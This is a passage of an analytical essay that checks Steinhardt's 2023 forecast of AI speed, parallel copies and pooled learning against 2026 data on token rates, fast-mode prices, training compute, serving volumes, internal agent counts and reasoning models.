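If multiplying the cost per token by *k* multiplies speed by *k*², cost should rise with the square root of speed. Fast modes allow a rough test of this. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed. At that maximum, each token should cost OpenAI about 58% more to produce, because the square root of 2.5 is 1.58.

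The cloud vendor Yotta Labs (2026) says Fast mode for GPT-6 Astra costs double the standard price. If the mode speeds up both models equally, customers pay 2 times as much for 2.5 times the speed, while the rule predicts 1.58 times as much. The rule would then underestimate the price by about the same factor as simple proportionality, which predicts 2.5 times the cost, would overestimate it, so the test doesn't favour either.

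Price is also a poor guide to cost here. OpenAI may charge whatever impatient customers will pay, and its profit on standard tokens isn't public. It also promises steadier speed at busy times in fast mode, which probably means keeping some chips in reserve. Since the 2.5-times speedup is a maximum, the usual gain is presumably smaller, which would put the price further above the rule's prediction.

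A larger speed-up would better distinguish the two possibilities. The rule predicts that 25 times the speed costs 5 times as much, whereas it would cost about 11 times as much if prices kept rising at the rate seen between standard and Fast mode. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 5 doesn't help, because it is also only roughly 2.5 times as fast as standard, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, or about 132 tokens a second and 16 times the human rate. Ultrafast mode is much faster, but it uses a different kind of chip, and the rule covers only the tradeoff between speed and output on the same hardware.

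### Waiting for the first token, the queue and the tools

Users also wait before the answer begins. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra takes about 3 seconds to start answering at its lowest effort setting and 200 seconds at its highest, largely because it first writes reasoning that the user doesn't see. It then writes at almost the same speed at both settings, so a 500-token answer, equal to a minute of human thought, takes about 13 seconds in total at the lowest setting and three and a half minutes at the highest.

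Long prompts add to the delay, because a model has to process the whole prompt before it can start to write. Epoch AI found that this wait grew faster than the length of the prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but followed a very different pattern for the two Claude models it timed. OpenAI also advertises Fast mode partly on its steady speed at peak times, so standard users can expect their speed to vary with demand.

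In longer tasks, much of the time may go to running programs and loading web pages. If writing takes three quarters of the time and tools take the rest, making the model write 25 times faster, from 5× to 125×, would make the whole task only about 3.6 times faster. Even instant writing would make it at most 4 times faster.

For the same reason, a model can finish sooner without writing faster. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra's measured writing speed is slightly below the 54 tokens per second implied for Sol. OpenAI also sped up the software that connects its models to a computer. On a second test, Mind2Web, OpenAI says Astra with the new software finishes tasks 1.9 times faster than Sol did with the old software.

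### Ordinary speed and the 125-fold option

At their standard speed, leading models already write at more than five times the human thinking rate, which is ahead of the forecast. Steinhardt chose that number because users would supposedly gain little from more speed. That reasoning has held up less well, since OpenAI charges double for its Fast mode and has added an even faster one. Cost looks like a better explanation for the standard speed.

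GPT-6 Astra is also only 8% to 18% faster than the 42 tokens a second that the forecast requires, so a somewhat larger or busier model in 2030 could fall short. However, speed would have to drop by a factor of ten to fall below Steinhardt's range.

No leading model has yet reached 125× on published figures, but OpenAI reports that Ultrafast mode reaches 72% of that speed, more than three years early. Leading models will therefore probably reach 125× by 2030. Under the forecast, that speed would also cost five times as much per operation, which nobody outside the companies can check yet. An independent measurement of a leading model running at 1,040 tokens a second, together with a public price, would test the forecast much better than any fast mode has so far.

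## Counting how many copies could run at once

When training ends, a developer still has its training chips and can use them to run copies of the model. Steinhardt's estimate of 1.8 million human-equivalent years of work relies on this. The training overhang is how much work those copies could do with as much computation as training took.

### Three forward passes for every training token

Suppose a model has *N* weights and trains on *D* tokens. In a forward pass, the chips multiply each weight by a number and add the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, so one token costs about 2*N* FLOP, a rule that *How fast can an LLM go?* also uses. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total for each training token is therefore about 6*N*:

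training cost = 6 × N × D

cost of one forward pass = 2 × N

training overhang = 6ND / 2N = 3D forward passes

The number of copies that could run at once depends only on the amount of training data. The size of the model cancels out because a larger model takes more compute to train and to run, by the same factor.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on about 300 billion tokens. Training on each token takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so the whole run took as much as 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes. Steinhardt got the same number by dividing GPT-3's training compute by the compute for one forward pass. A person thinking 500 tokens a minute would need about 3,400 years to think that many tokens.

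### From 3,400 years to 1.8 million

For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. He then used the Chinchilla scaling law, DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers make the best use of extra compute by increasing model size and training data at the same rate. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so each should grow with the square root of compute. The square root of 33,000 is about 180, which raises the overhang to about 620,000 years.

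By the same law, GPT-3 was four times too large for its training compute. A model a quarter of the size could have trained on four times as much data with the same compute. Correcting for this brings the overhang to about 2.5 million years.

Steinhardt then considered what would happen if developers ran out of text. In his pessimistic case, good text runs out in 2026 and nothing can replace it, so the overhang grows only 8-fold instead of 180-fold. In his optimistic case, models write their own training data. He took a published method in which a model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and assumed that 5 of them are good enough to train on. Each useful solution takes 6.4 forward passes to produce and the equivalent of 2 more for the backward pass, or 8.4 in total instead of 3. That would raise the growth to about 300-fold. He settled on 100-fold, within a range of 12 to 200, and gave the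 result as 1.8 million years.

Multiplying 3,400 × 4 × 100 gives 1.36 million, not 1.8 million, which would take about 130-fold growth. That gap is small compared with his uncertainty, but the gap at the low end of his range is larger. Twelvefold growth gives about 163,000 years, while his published low end is 400,000.

The estimate also depends on how developers divide computation between model size and training data. Metaculus forecasters expected the largest model of 2030 to have 2.5 × 10¹⁵ weights. Steinhardt noted that with a model that large, the overhang would be no bigger than GPT-3's, but he didn't use that forecast because he thought the largest model would probably not be the best one. His own figures imply a model of about 10 trillion weights trained on about 158 trillion tokens, so his estimate of the number of copies depends on developers using that much training data.

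### How many machines the work would need

A human-equivalent year contains 8,760 hours of continuous thought, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. The forecast is therefore equivalent to about 7.9 million working years, considerably more than the headline number.

The claim that the model could finish this work in 2.4 months is harder to defend, because the company would have to repeat all the computation of the training run in that time. Elsewhere in the post, Steinhardt assumed that training could take up to 1.2 years. If it took that long, the company would need six times as many machines to finish in 2.4 months. With only the machines it had used for training, it could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at five times human speed. A shorter training run would imply more machines and so a smaller gap. Steinhardt also thought that a determined company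 could buy enough hardware to run about ten times as many copies, but the 2.4-month example would already require more than half of that hardware.

Tom Davidson found the error in the faster example. Running one copy at 125 times human speed takes as much hardware as running 125 copies at five times human speed, and dividing 1.8 million by 125 gives 14,400 copies.

Steinhardt had divided by 5 instead and got 360,000. Total output falls by a factor of 5, but he applied that factor to the number of copies, as if each copy still worked at the old speed. His 360,000 fast copies would have done five times as much work as the original 1.8 million on the same hardware. A commenter who passed on the correction noted that this meant free computation, and Steinhardt agreed it was a mistake.

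| Speed of each copy | Copies, with enough hardware for the 2.4-month example | Copies, on the training hardware after a 1.2-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 1× human | 9 million | 1.5 million |
| 5× human | 1.8 million | 300,000 |
| 125× human | 14,400 | 2,400 |

Each of the 14,400 copies could still do a year's work in three days, but together they would need a full year to do 1.8 million years of work. The fast setting is therefore better suited to problems that a few thousand workers can solve quickly than to problems that need millions of workers.

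### Why other forecasters expected more copies

Ajeya Cotra and Davidson had estimated similar quantities and got larger numbers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, followed Cotra's approach in 2022 and wrote that the computation used to train a human-level model could run 100 million copies for a year each.

Most of the difference comes from the size of the training run. Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ FLOP, a hundred times Steinhardt's figure. Under square-root scaling, a hundred times the computation allows ten times as many copies, so Steinhardt would have expected about 18 million from the same run. He considered 100 million a bit high.

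Steinhardt guessed that Cotra and Davidson got larger numbers mainly because he had allowed for a shortage of text. That can't explain much of his gap with Karnofsky, since the allowance only lowered Steinhardt's estimate from 2.5 to 1.8 million copies. Without it, he would have had 25 million copies at 10³⁰ FLOP, still a quarter of Karnofsky's number. The rest of the gap comes from the compute needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's numbers imply about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for each second of a copy's work, and Steinhardt's, scaled up to the same training run, imply nearly six times that. If human-level work needs a much smaller model than the scaling law suggests, Karnofsky's estimate will be more accurate.

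### Training runs since 2023

An outside estimate from 2025 put the training computation of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that is right, training computation reached the on-track value for December 2026, 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a year early. The estimate is very uncertain because outsiders have to infer it from the number of chips and the length of the run.

From there, training runs would have to grow another 20-fold by the middle of 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year. Chip supply is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer could therefore reach 10²⁸ FLOP even if its largest training run used a shrinking share of the world's chips.

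Some developers of open models publish how many tokens they trained on, which allows a more direct test of the overhang. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. Tripling that and dividing by the 263 million tokens in a human-equivalent year gives about 178,000 years. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models of April 2025, and the same calculation gives about 411,000 years.

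Steinhardt guessed 130,000 years for GPT-4. Growth at a constant rate from there to 1.8 million would put the overhang at about 200,000 years when Meta released Llama 3.1, 270,000 when Alibaba released Qwen3, and 490,000 now. Llama 3.1 was slightly below that path and Qwen3 was well above it. Neither was the strongest model of its time, and the companies that make the strongest models don't disclose their data, so this is only moderate evidence that the forecast is on track.

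Developers also have a commercial reason to train smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla law prescribes. The law gives the best model for a given training budget, but that budget doesn't include the cost of running the model. A company with many customers can save money by training a smaller model for longer, because it costs less to run. Llama 3.1 405B had about 38 training tokens per weight, nearly double the law's ratio of about 20. If developers keep doing this, the overhang will grow faster than the square root of training computation.

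Counting operations can still overstate how many copies the chips could run, because a chip generates text efficiently only when it serves many users at once. *How fast can an LLM go?* gives an example in which a batch needs about 295 tokens to use the chip's full arithmetic capacity.

This loss seems to be shrinking. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing power could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

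### Tokens that companies already serve

The overhang describes what a company could run, but converting token counts into an equivalent number of people gives a rough estimate of how much companies actually run. A person thinking nonstop at 500 tokens a minute would get through 720,000 tokens a day.

*Output per frontier AI model* (Thompson, 2026) collects several early figures. In March 2021, OpenAI said that GPT-3 was writing 4.5 billion words a day, or about 6 billion tokens. In July 2024, its small model GPT-4o mini was processing more than 200 billion tokens a day. In a recorded conversation in December 2025, a speaker suggested, as a rough guess, that one AI company might be generating around 10 trillion tokens a day.

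The latest counts are much larger. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported that the company's APIs, which let other software use its models, were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (O'Shei, 2026, *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*). China used more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). Exame's *O paradoxo dos tokens* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Exponential View of more than 30 quadrillion tokens a month worldwide.

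Most of these counts combine the tokens that models read with those they write. Steinhardt timed models only while they wrote, so reading isn't part of what he meant by thinking. None of the combined counts gives the share that models wrote, so the last column below assumes, as an illustration, that they wrote one token in ten.

| Count | Tokens a day | People, if every token counts | People, if models wrote a tenth |
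|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, March 2021 (written only) | 6 billion | 8,300 | does not apply |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | 200 billion | 280,000 | 28,000 |
| One AI company, December 2025 (written only, a rough guess) | 10 trillion | 14 million | does not apply |
| Google's APIs, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 64 million | 6.4 million |
| China, June 2026 | 500 trillion | 690 million | 69 million |
| World, 2026 | 1,000 trillion | 1.4 billion | 140 million |

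Even if Google's models write only one token in ten, they produce the same amount of text as 6.4 million people could think in the same time. That is about four times the 1.5 million human-speed copies that Steinhardt expected one company's training hardware to support in 2030. Google would fall below his figure only if its models wrote less than about one token in 43.

However, this is weaker support for the forecast than it looks. Steinhardt was counting copies of a leading model, while Google's total covers all the models it offers through its APIs, including small and cheap ones. Google also has far more chips than any single training run uses. O'Shei thinks a significant part of the volume comes from Google's own search and office products, though he gives no breakdown. Summarising search results, even millions of times a day, is quite different from doing the work of millions of researchers.

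The share of tokens that reach users as answers also appears to be falling. In Exponential View figures reported by Exame, total tokens grew 39-fold between January 2025 and April 2026 while output tokens grew 30-fold, so output's share fell by about a quarter. The consultancy treats hidden reasoning as a production cost instead of useful output. Hidden reasoning should count under Steinhardt's measure, because it is the part of a model's work most like thought.

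The number of people also depends on how much one person is assumed to produce in a day. Thompson assumes 20,000 words, or about 27,000 tokens, which is a twenty-seventh of what Steinhardt assumes for a person who thinks without rest. Using Thompson's figure would make every number of people in the table 27 times larger.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the heaviest user at the company consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman, dezvăluire din interiorul OpenAI*. If models wrote all of those tokens, they would match the thinking of about 4,600 people. About six years earlier, the heaviest user used about 100,000 tokens a month, or a little over three hours of human thought. Altman also said that cost had suddenly become a huge problem for customers. Even if there is enough hardware to run more copies, customers need enough work for them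 to justify the cost.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a direct count of copies at work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000.

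As a rough comparison, the constant-growth path has an overhang of 490,000 years and a training run of 1.2 years, which would support about 82,000 copies today at five times human speed. Anthropic's 30,000 agents are more than a third of that. This count leaves out the company's other internal platforms and all its customers, so it can clearly run many more copies.

The number is also a poor measure of how much work the agents do. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions that month. If those decisions came from the same 30,000 agents, each made about one every 80 seconds on average. An agent might spend the time between decisions writing, waiting for a program to finish, or doing nothing.

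OpenAI measures running time instead. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans' (OpenAI, 2026). *The work now within reach* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a workday as eight hours, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work that day. At that ratio, a company would need about 29,000 researchers to keep 30,000 agents busy all day, far more than Anthropic has. Either Anthropic relies on agents much more heavily, or it counts agents that are open but idle. OpenAI's number is probably out of date, since Epoch AI found that its researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month.

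Neither measure shows how much useful work the agents do. In August, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development, meaning Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. According to Mint, Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully on its own. People also still set the research priorities at OpenAI.

Some research work divides easily among copies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results given its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A company could give each copy a different paper, and no copy would have to wait for another.

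Anthropic has 30,000 agents running day and night, but their effect on its research as a whole has been much smaller than that number might suggest. Anthropic said in its risk report for August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's November estimate was higher, at about double the historical rate of progress.

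This is partly because people still have to check the results. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code*. More copies would produce more code for the same reviewers to read, so the company would gain little from them until it could trust the agents' work with less review.

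## Correcting speed and copy counts for models that reason before they answer

In 2023 a model's output was mostly the answer, so counting tokens gave a fair idea of how much work it had done. Leading models now write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, which users often don't see. Steinhardt's 2023 forecast makes no allowance for this. He expected progress to come mainly from larger training runs. He also observed that a chain of thought, the steps a model writes on the way to an answer, stopped being useful after a few thousand tokens, though he listed better chains of thought among the easy improvements still available in mathematics. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, fifteen months after his post.

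### How reasoning models work

A developer takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, so nobody has to write out the right steps for the model to copy. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition question with a numerical solution or a coding task with tests. The program marks the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Over many problems, the model learns to write longer chains of reasoning in which it tries an approach, checks the result and goes back after a mistake.

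The longer chains seem to bring most of the gain. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, separated the two effects in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the extra training raised the score by 6 percentage points when the model wrote no more than before. It also taught the model to use chains up to 30 times as long well, which added 28 points. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from computation that someone has to pay for every time the model is used.

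A model can also make several attempts at once. If each has a probability *p* of being right and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 83%. In practice the gain is smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways. Something also has to pick out the right attempt, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check and hard for a business plan. Running the attempts in parallel adds little waiting time, but eight attempts occupy eight copies of the model.

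### A 500-token answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning

Suppose a task needs an answer of 500 tokens, and the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra writes about 47 tokens a second, or 5.6 times the human thinking rate, so it would take 11 seconds to write the answer alone but 7.3 minutes to write the reasoning and the answer. At its April 2023 speed, GPT-4 would have needed 42 minutes, and it would probably have got stuck long before the end.

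Whether 7.3 minutes is fast depends on how long a person would need:

effective speed = raw speed × tokens a person would think / tokens the model writes

Someone who needs half an hour uses about 15,000 tokens of thought, so Astra's effective speed is 5.6 × 15,000 / 20,500, or 4.1 times the person's. The same ratio corrects the number of copies. Steinhardt expected one company's training hardware to run 1.5 million copies at human speed. The last column below shows how many people those copies would match on this task.

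| Time a person needs | Effective speed of the model | People matched by 1.5 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.14× | 37,000 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4× | 370,000 |
| 30 minutes | 4.1× | 1.1 million |
| 41 minutes | 5.6× | 1.5 million |
| 2 hours | 17× | 4.4 million |

The correction can raise or lower the estimates, depending on how long the task takes a person. On a task that takes a person less than about 17 minutes, the model would fall below the on-track speed of 2.3×. On one that takes more than 41 minutes, the model writes fewer tokens than the person would think, so Steinhardt's count of copies is too low. The table also assumes that the model succeeds as often as the person and makes one attempt. Running eight attempts in parallel would not change the speeds but would divide the last column by eight.

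The figure of 20,000 tokens is illustrative but not extreme. Astra's wait of about 200 seconds at its highest effort setting is long enough to write roughly 9,400 tokens. Harder tasks usually take more reasoning, so a real two-hour task might well need more than 20,000 tokens, which would reduce the model's advantage in the last row.

Long chains of reasoning also use up memory, because while a model writes, the chips store intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, separately for each user. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate, based on this limit, that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will particularly affect long-running agent work and raise the price of the best models, though more efficient serving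 should offset part of it.

### How reinforcement learning changes the overhang

The training overhang equals three forward passes for every training token only if the developer already has the text. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write the text first, and much of it is not useful for training. Steinhardt's optimistic case already assumed that models would write their own training data.

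Let *D* be the number of tokens in pre-training, the first stage, which uses ordinary text. Let *R* be the number the model writes during reinforcement learning, and *f* the share of those it learns from. On Steinhardt's accounting, writing takes *R* forward passes and the backward passes cost as much as another 2*fR*:

training overhang = 3D + (1 + 2f)R forward passes

The published size of a training set is no longer enough to calculate the overhang, because developers rarely disclose *R*. The figure of 411,000 human-equivalent years for Alibaba's Qwen3, calculated from its pre-training data, is therefore a minimum.

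*R* was small for the first reasoning models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that their total training computation was around 1.01 times that of their base models. A July 2025 chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

If developers split GPT-2030's 10²⁸ FLOP equally in this way, the optimal model under the Chinchilla law would be about 1.4 times smaller, because pre-training would use half as much compute. A smaller model takes less computation to run. Since the total computation is unchanged, the overhang grows by the same factor, from 1.8 million to about 2.5 million human-equivalent years. This increase is small compared with Steinhardt's range of 0.4 to 10 million.

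### Higher scores without a larger model

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Two of Alibaba's models show how much reasoning adds at a fixed size. In July 2025 the company released a reasoning version and an ordinary version of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The reasoning version scored 144.8 and the ordinary version scored 139.0. The gap of nearly six points equals about a year of progress at the slower rate, and the uncertainty ranges for the two scores don't overlap.

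Capability has even risen while training computation fell. GPT-5 scored over 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier, yet Epoch AI (2025) concluded that GPT-5 had used less training computation. A forecast of skills based on the size of training runs would have missed this increase. Epoch AI expected training computation to rise again with GPT-6.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change of pace more formally by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures and checking how well each predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows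 a model five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on.

The WeirdML result is weak evidence by itself, because it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But the other three measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, so the finding is weak evidence of how fast models are improving at persuasion or choosing research questions. Epoch AI also cautions that the data can't be used to determine what caused the acceleration, because longer outputs, more reinforcement learning and heavier use of inference-time compute arrived within months of each other.

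Reasoning can replace training only up to a point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens. Before that point, a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score.

### What a finished task costs

A developer trains a model once, but reasoning uses extra compute every time the model answers. Ord thinks this need for extra compute will last. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundred times as much inference compute raised the score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference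 compute.

Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training bill by 5.5. Ord therefore expects most further gains from reinforcement learning to require longer chains of reasoning, which raise the cost of each use.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely through longer chains of reasoning, but disputes how long the cost will last. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, but its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI very roughly estimates the general trend at a five- to tenfold fall each year. If reasoning on the example task shrank by the same proportion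 as on FrontierMath, it would fall from 20,000 tokens to about 2,300, and Astra would finish in one minute instead of seven.

Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure shaky. It depends on slopes read from a few points. In a comparison of training methods at a much smaller scale, one method had more than twice the slope of another. Epoch AI also objects that OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's axis, but this objection is weaker because Ord found another version with the relative numbers on it.

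Price studies give very different answers, partly because they measure different things. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks the cheapest ways to reach a given benchmark score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds an index for the whole market from 21,024 posted prices, adjusted for model quality. It also reports the result of a study by Emberson and Roodman of the falling cost of completing tasks.

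| What the study priced | Change in price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A token, adjusted for quality, across the market | Down about 40% a year | Zhu |
| A completed task, adjusted for quality, across the market | No decline established | Zhu |
| A given benchmark score, from the cheapest models | 5 to 10 times cheaper a year | Gundlach and colleagues |
| A completed task, from the cheapest models | About 13 times cheaper a year | Emberson and Roodman, cited by Zhu |
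| A full benchmark run, whatever the score | Flat or rising | Gundlach and colleagues |

Zhu's result for completed tasks doesn't refute the faster estimates, because all its token counts date from the summer of 2026 and it covers only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold over two years, but this older figure is of little use here because Epoch AI says the underlying work didn't account for reasoning models.

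Gundlach and colleagues found that an old capability quickly gets cheaper, while the newest models stay expensive because they are larger and reason for longer. Both sides can therefore be partly right. The cost of the newest models matters more for the 2023 forecast, because Steinhardt was counting copies of a leading model.

Models can also cost more to run because they are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a person also costs more for ten hours than for one. Redwood, an AI safety group, proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. It suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on raising that fraction, but its charts use invented data for illustration. Ord takes the opposite view of agents, arguing in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*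 that their costs may be growing even faster than the length of their tasks. Epoch AI objects that his figures include only models that led the field when they came out, and so leave out later price drops.

### Whether transformers learn general procedures

Reasoning models are also relevant to the 2023 objection that transformers learn shortcuts. The researcher who raised it, posting as xuan, cited papers including *Faith and Fate*, which found that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching parts of the calculation to patterns from training. A network that learned multiplication this way may do well on three-digit numbers but fail on ten-digit ones. More data may not help, because a large enough network can hold enough shortcuts to fit all the data.

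One reply was that such results have little bearing on transformers in practical use, where even simple software around the model extends what it can do. A chain of thought also extends what a model can do. One forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the problem. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* gives this as part of the reason GPT-3 could not divide large numbers in one go. When a model writes down an intermediate result, its next forward pass can start from there. A model with 100 layers can perform 100 sequential steps in one pass, but up to two million over 20,000 tokens.

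This answers an objection about what transformers can compute, but xuan's objection was mainly about what they learn. She accepted that some versions could in principle compute anything, but thought they would learn general procedures only if people limited the network's capacity or supervised its steps so closely that they might as well program the procedure themselves. Reasoning models are evidence against that view, because developers get large gains by rewarding correct answers without writing out the steps. They don't refute it, because a high score could also come from learning many more shortcuts.

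Models are also getting better at answering problems without writing any reasoning. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) reported how Astra did on 37 benchmarks when told to give its final answer immediately. Astra wrote no hidden reasoning tokens. It scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, where GPT-5.5 scored 1%. On competition mathematics it scored 77%, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. It also answered every question correctly in a test that requires following up to ten links from one fact to another, but solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles.

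By the test's main estimate, Astra has a 50% chance of succeeding without a chain of thought on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. GPT-5.5's figure was 3 minutes. *Think Fast*, an earlier study that used the same tests, had predicted that models would not reach 30 minutes until the end of the decade.

The estimate depends heavily on an assumption, however, and is much less well established than the rise in raw scores. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it would fail. A direct fit gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got 19 minutes. Adding three instead of ten can give 43 minutes, and dropping the benchmarks that Astra had nearly maxed out gives 9 minutes. A commenter asked what evidence supported the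 zeros, and the reply was that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles. On the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable result of their own, the median was only about 2 to 3 minutes, close to GPT-5.5's overall figure.

If the estimate of 15 to 40 minutes is about right, some of the reasoning tokens in the worked example are already unnecessary. On a half-hour task that Astra could answer without reasoning first, it would produce the 500 tokens about 170 times faster than a person, though it might be wrong half the time.

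### Which 2023 assumptions failed

| Assumption in 2023 | What happened | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought stop being useful after a few thousand tokens | Reinforcement learning made much longer chains useful | Skills arrive earlier than forecast |
| A token from a model does the work of a token of human thought | A short answer can take thousands of tokens of reasoning | Speed and useful copies are too high for short tasks, but can be too low for long ones |
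| The overhang is three times the training tokens | Reinforcement learning adds computation without adding weights | The overhang is too low |
| Better skills come mainly from larger training runs | Models of the same size improved by reasoning | Skills arrive earlier, from models that cost less per token |

Steinhardt himself flagged the token assumption, which is the only one of the four that could lower his numbers if it is wrong. The size of the reduction depends on how many tokens a leading model uses on tasks that people have also been timed on. METR's timed tasks are good for measuring this because Ord has already studied what models cost to run on them.

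## Testing the claim that copies pool what they learn

Steinhardt's forecast of 2,500 human-equivalent years of pooled learning a day depends on an argument with four steps:

1. A developer can average what the copies learn and apply the result to all of them.
2. Averaging over a very large number of copies wastes little of what they learn.
3. A leading developer will run about a million copies at once.
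4. Together, those copies gain a million days of experience every day, or about 2,700 years before Steinhardt's rounding.

### Averaging a million lessons

For each piece of experience, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which each weight should change to improve the result. When many machines train one model, each works on different examples, and the system averages their gradients:

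new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here *g*₁ to *g*_B are the gradients from the *B* examples in a batch, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The result is the same as if one machine had worked through all the examples. Developers already train large models this way, so the first step of the argument is sound.

Each gradient is partly noise. For example, a user might reject a good answer after a change of plan. Averaging cancels much of the noise, but once most of it is gone, more examples barely change the average. The critical batch size, *B*_c, marks roughly where this happens. Steinhardt relied on a 2018 analysis by Sam McCandlish and colleagues. In their model, an example in a batch of size *B* contributes this fraction of what it would contribute in a very small batch:

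1 / (1 + B / B_c)

Each example keeps 91% of its value at a tenth of the critical size, 50% at the critical size, and 9% at ten times the critical size.

Steinhardt expected little waste because batches in the millions are routine. But developers usually count language-model batches in tokens, and a million copies writing at the human thinking rate would produce 8.3 million tokens a second. To use all of that output in batches of 8.3 million tokens, a company would have to update the weights every second. If it updated them every five hours, each update would have to cover 150 billion tokens. Steinhardt gave no critical batch size for learning from conversations, so it is unclear how much of the output would be wasted.

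Noisier feedback raises the critical batch size, since it takes more examples to cancel the noise. Pooling then wastes less experience, but only because the model learns so little from each conversation. A model could therefore pool a million days of experience efficiently and still learn much less from them than a person would.

### Daily users passed the forecast level in 2025

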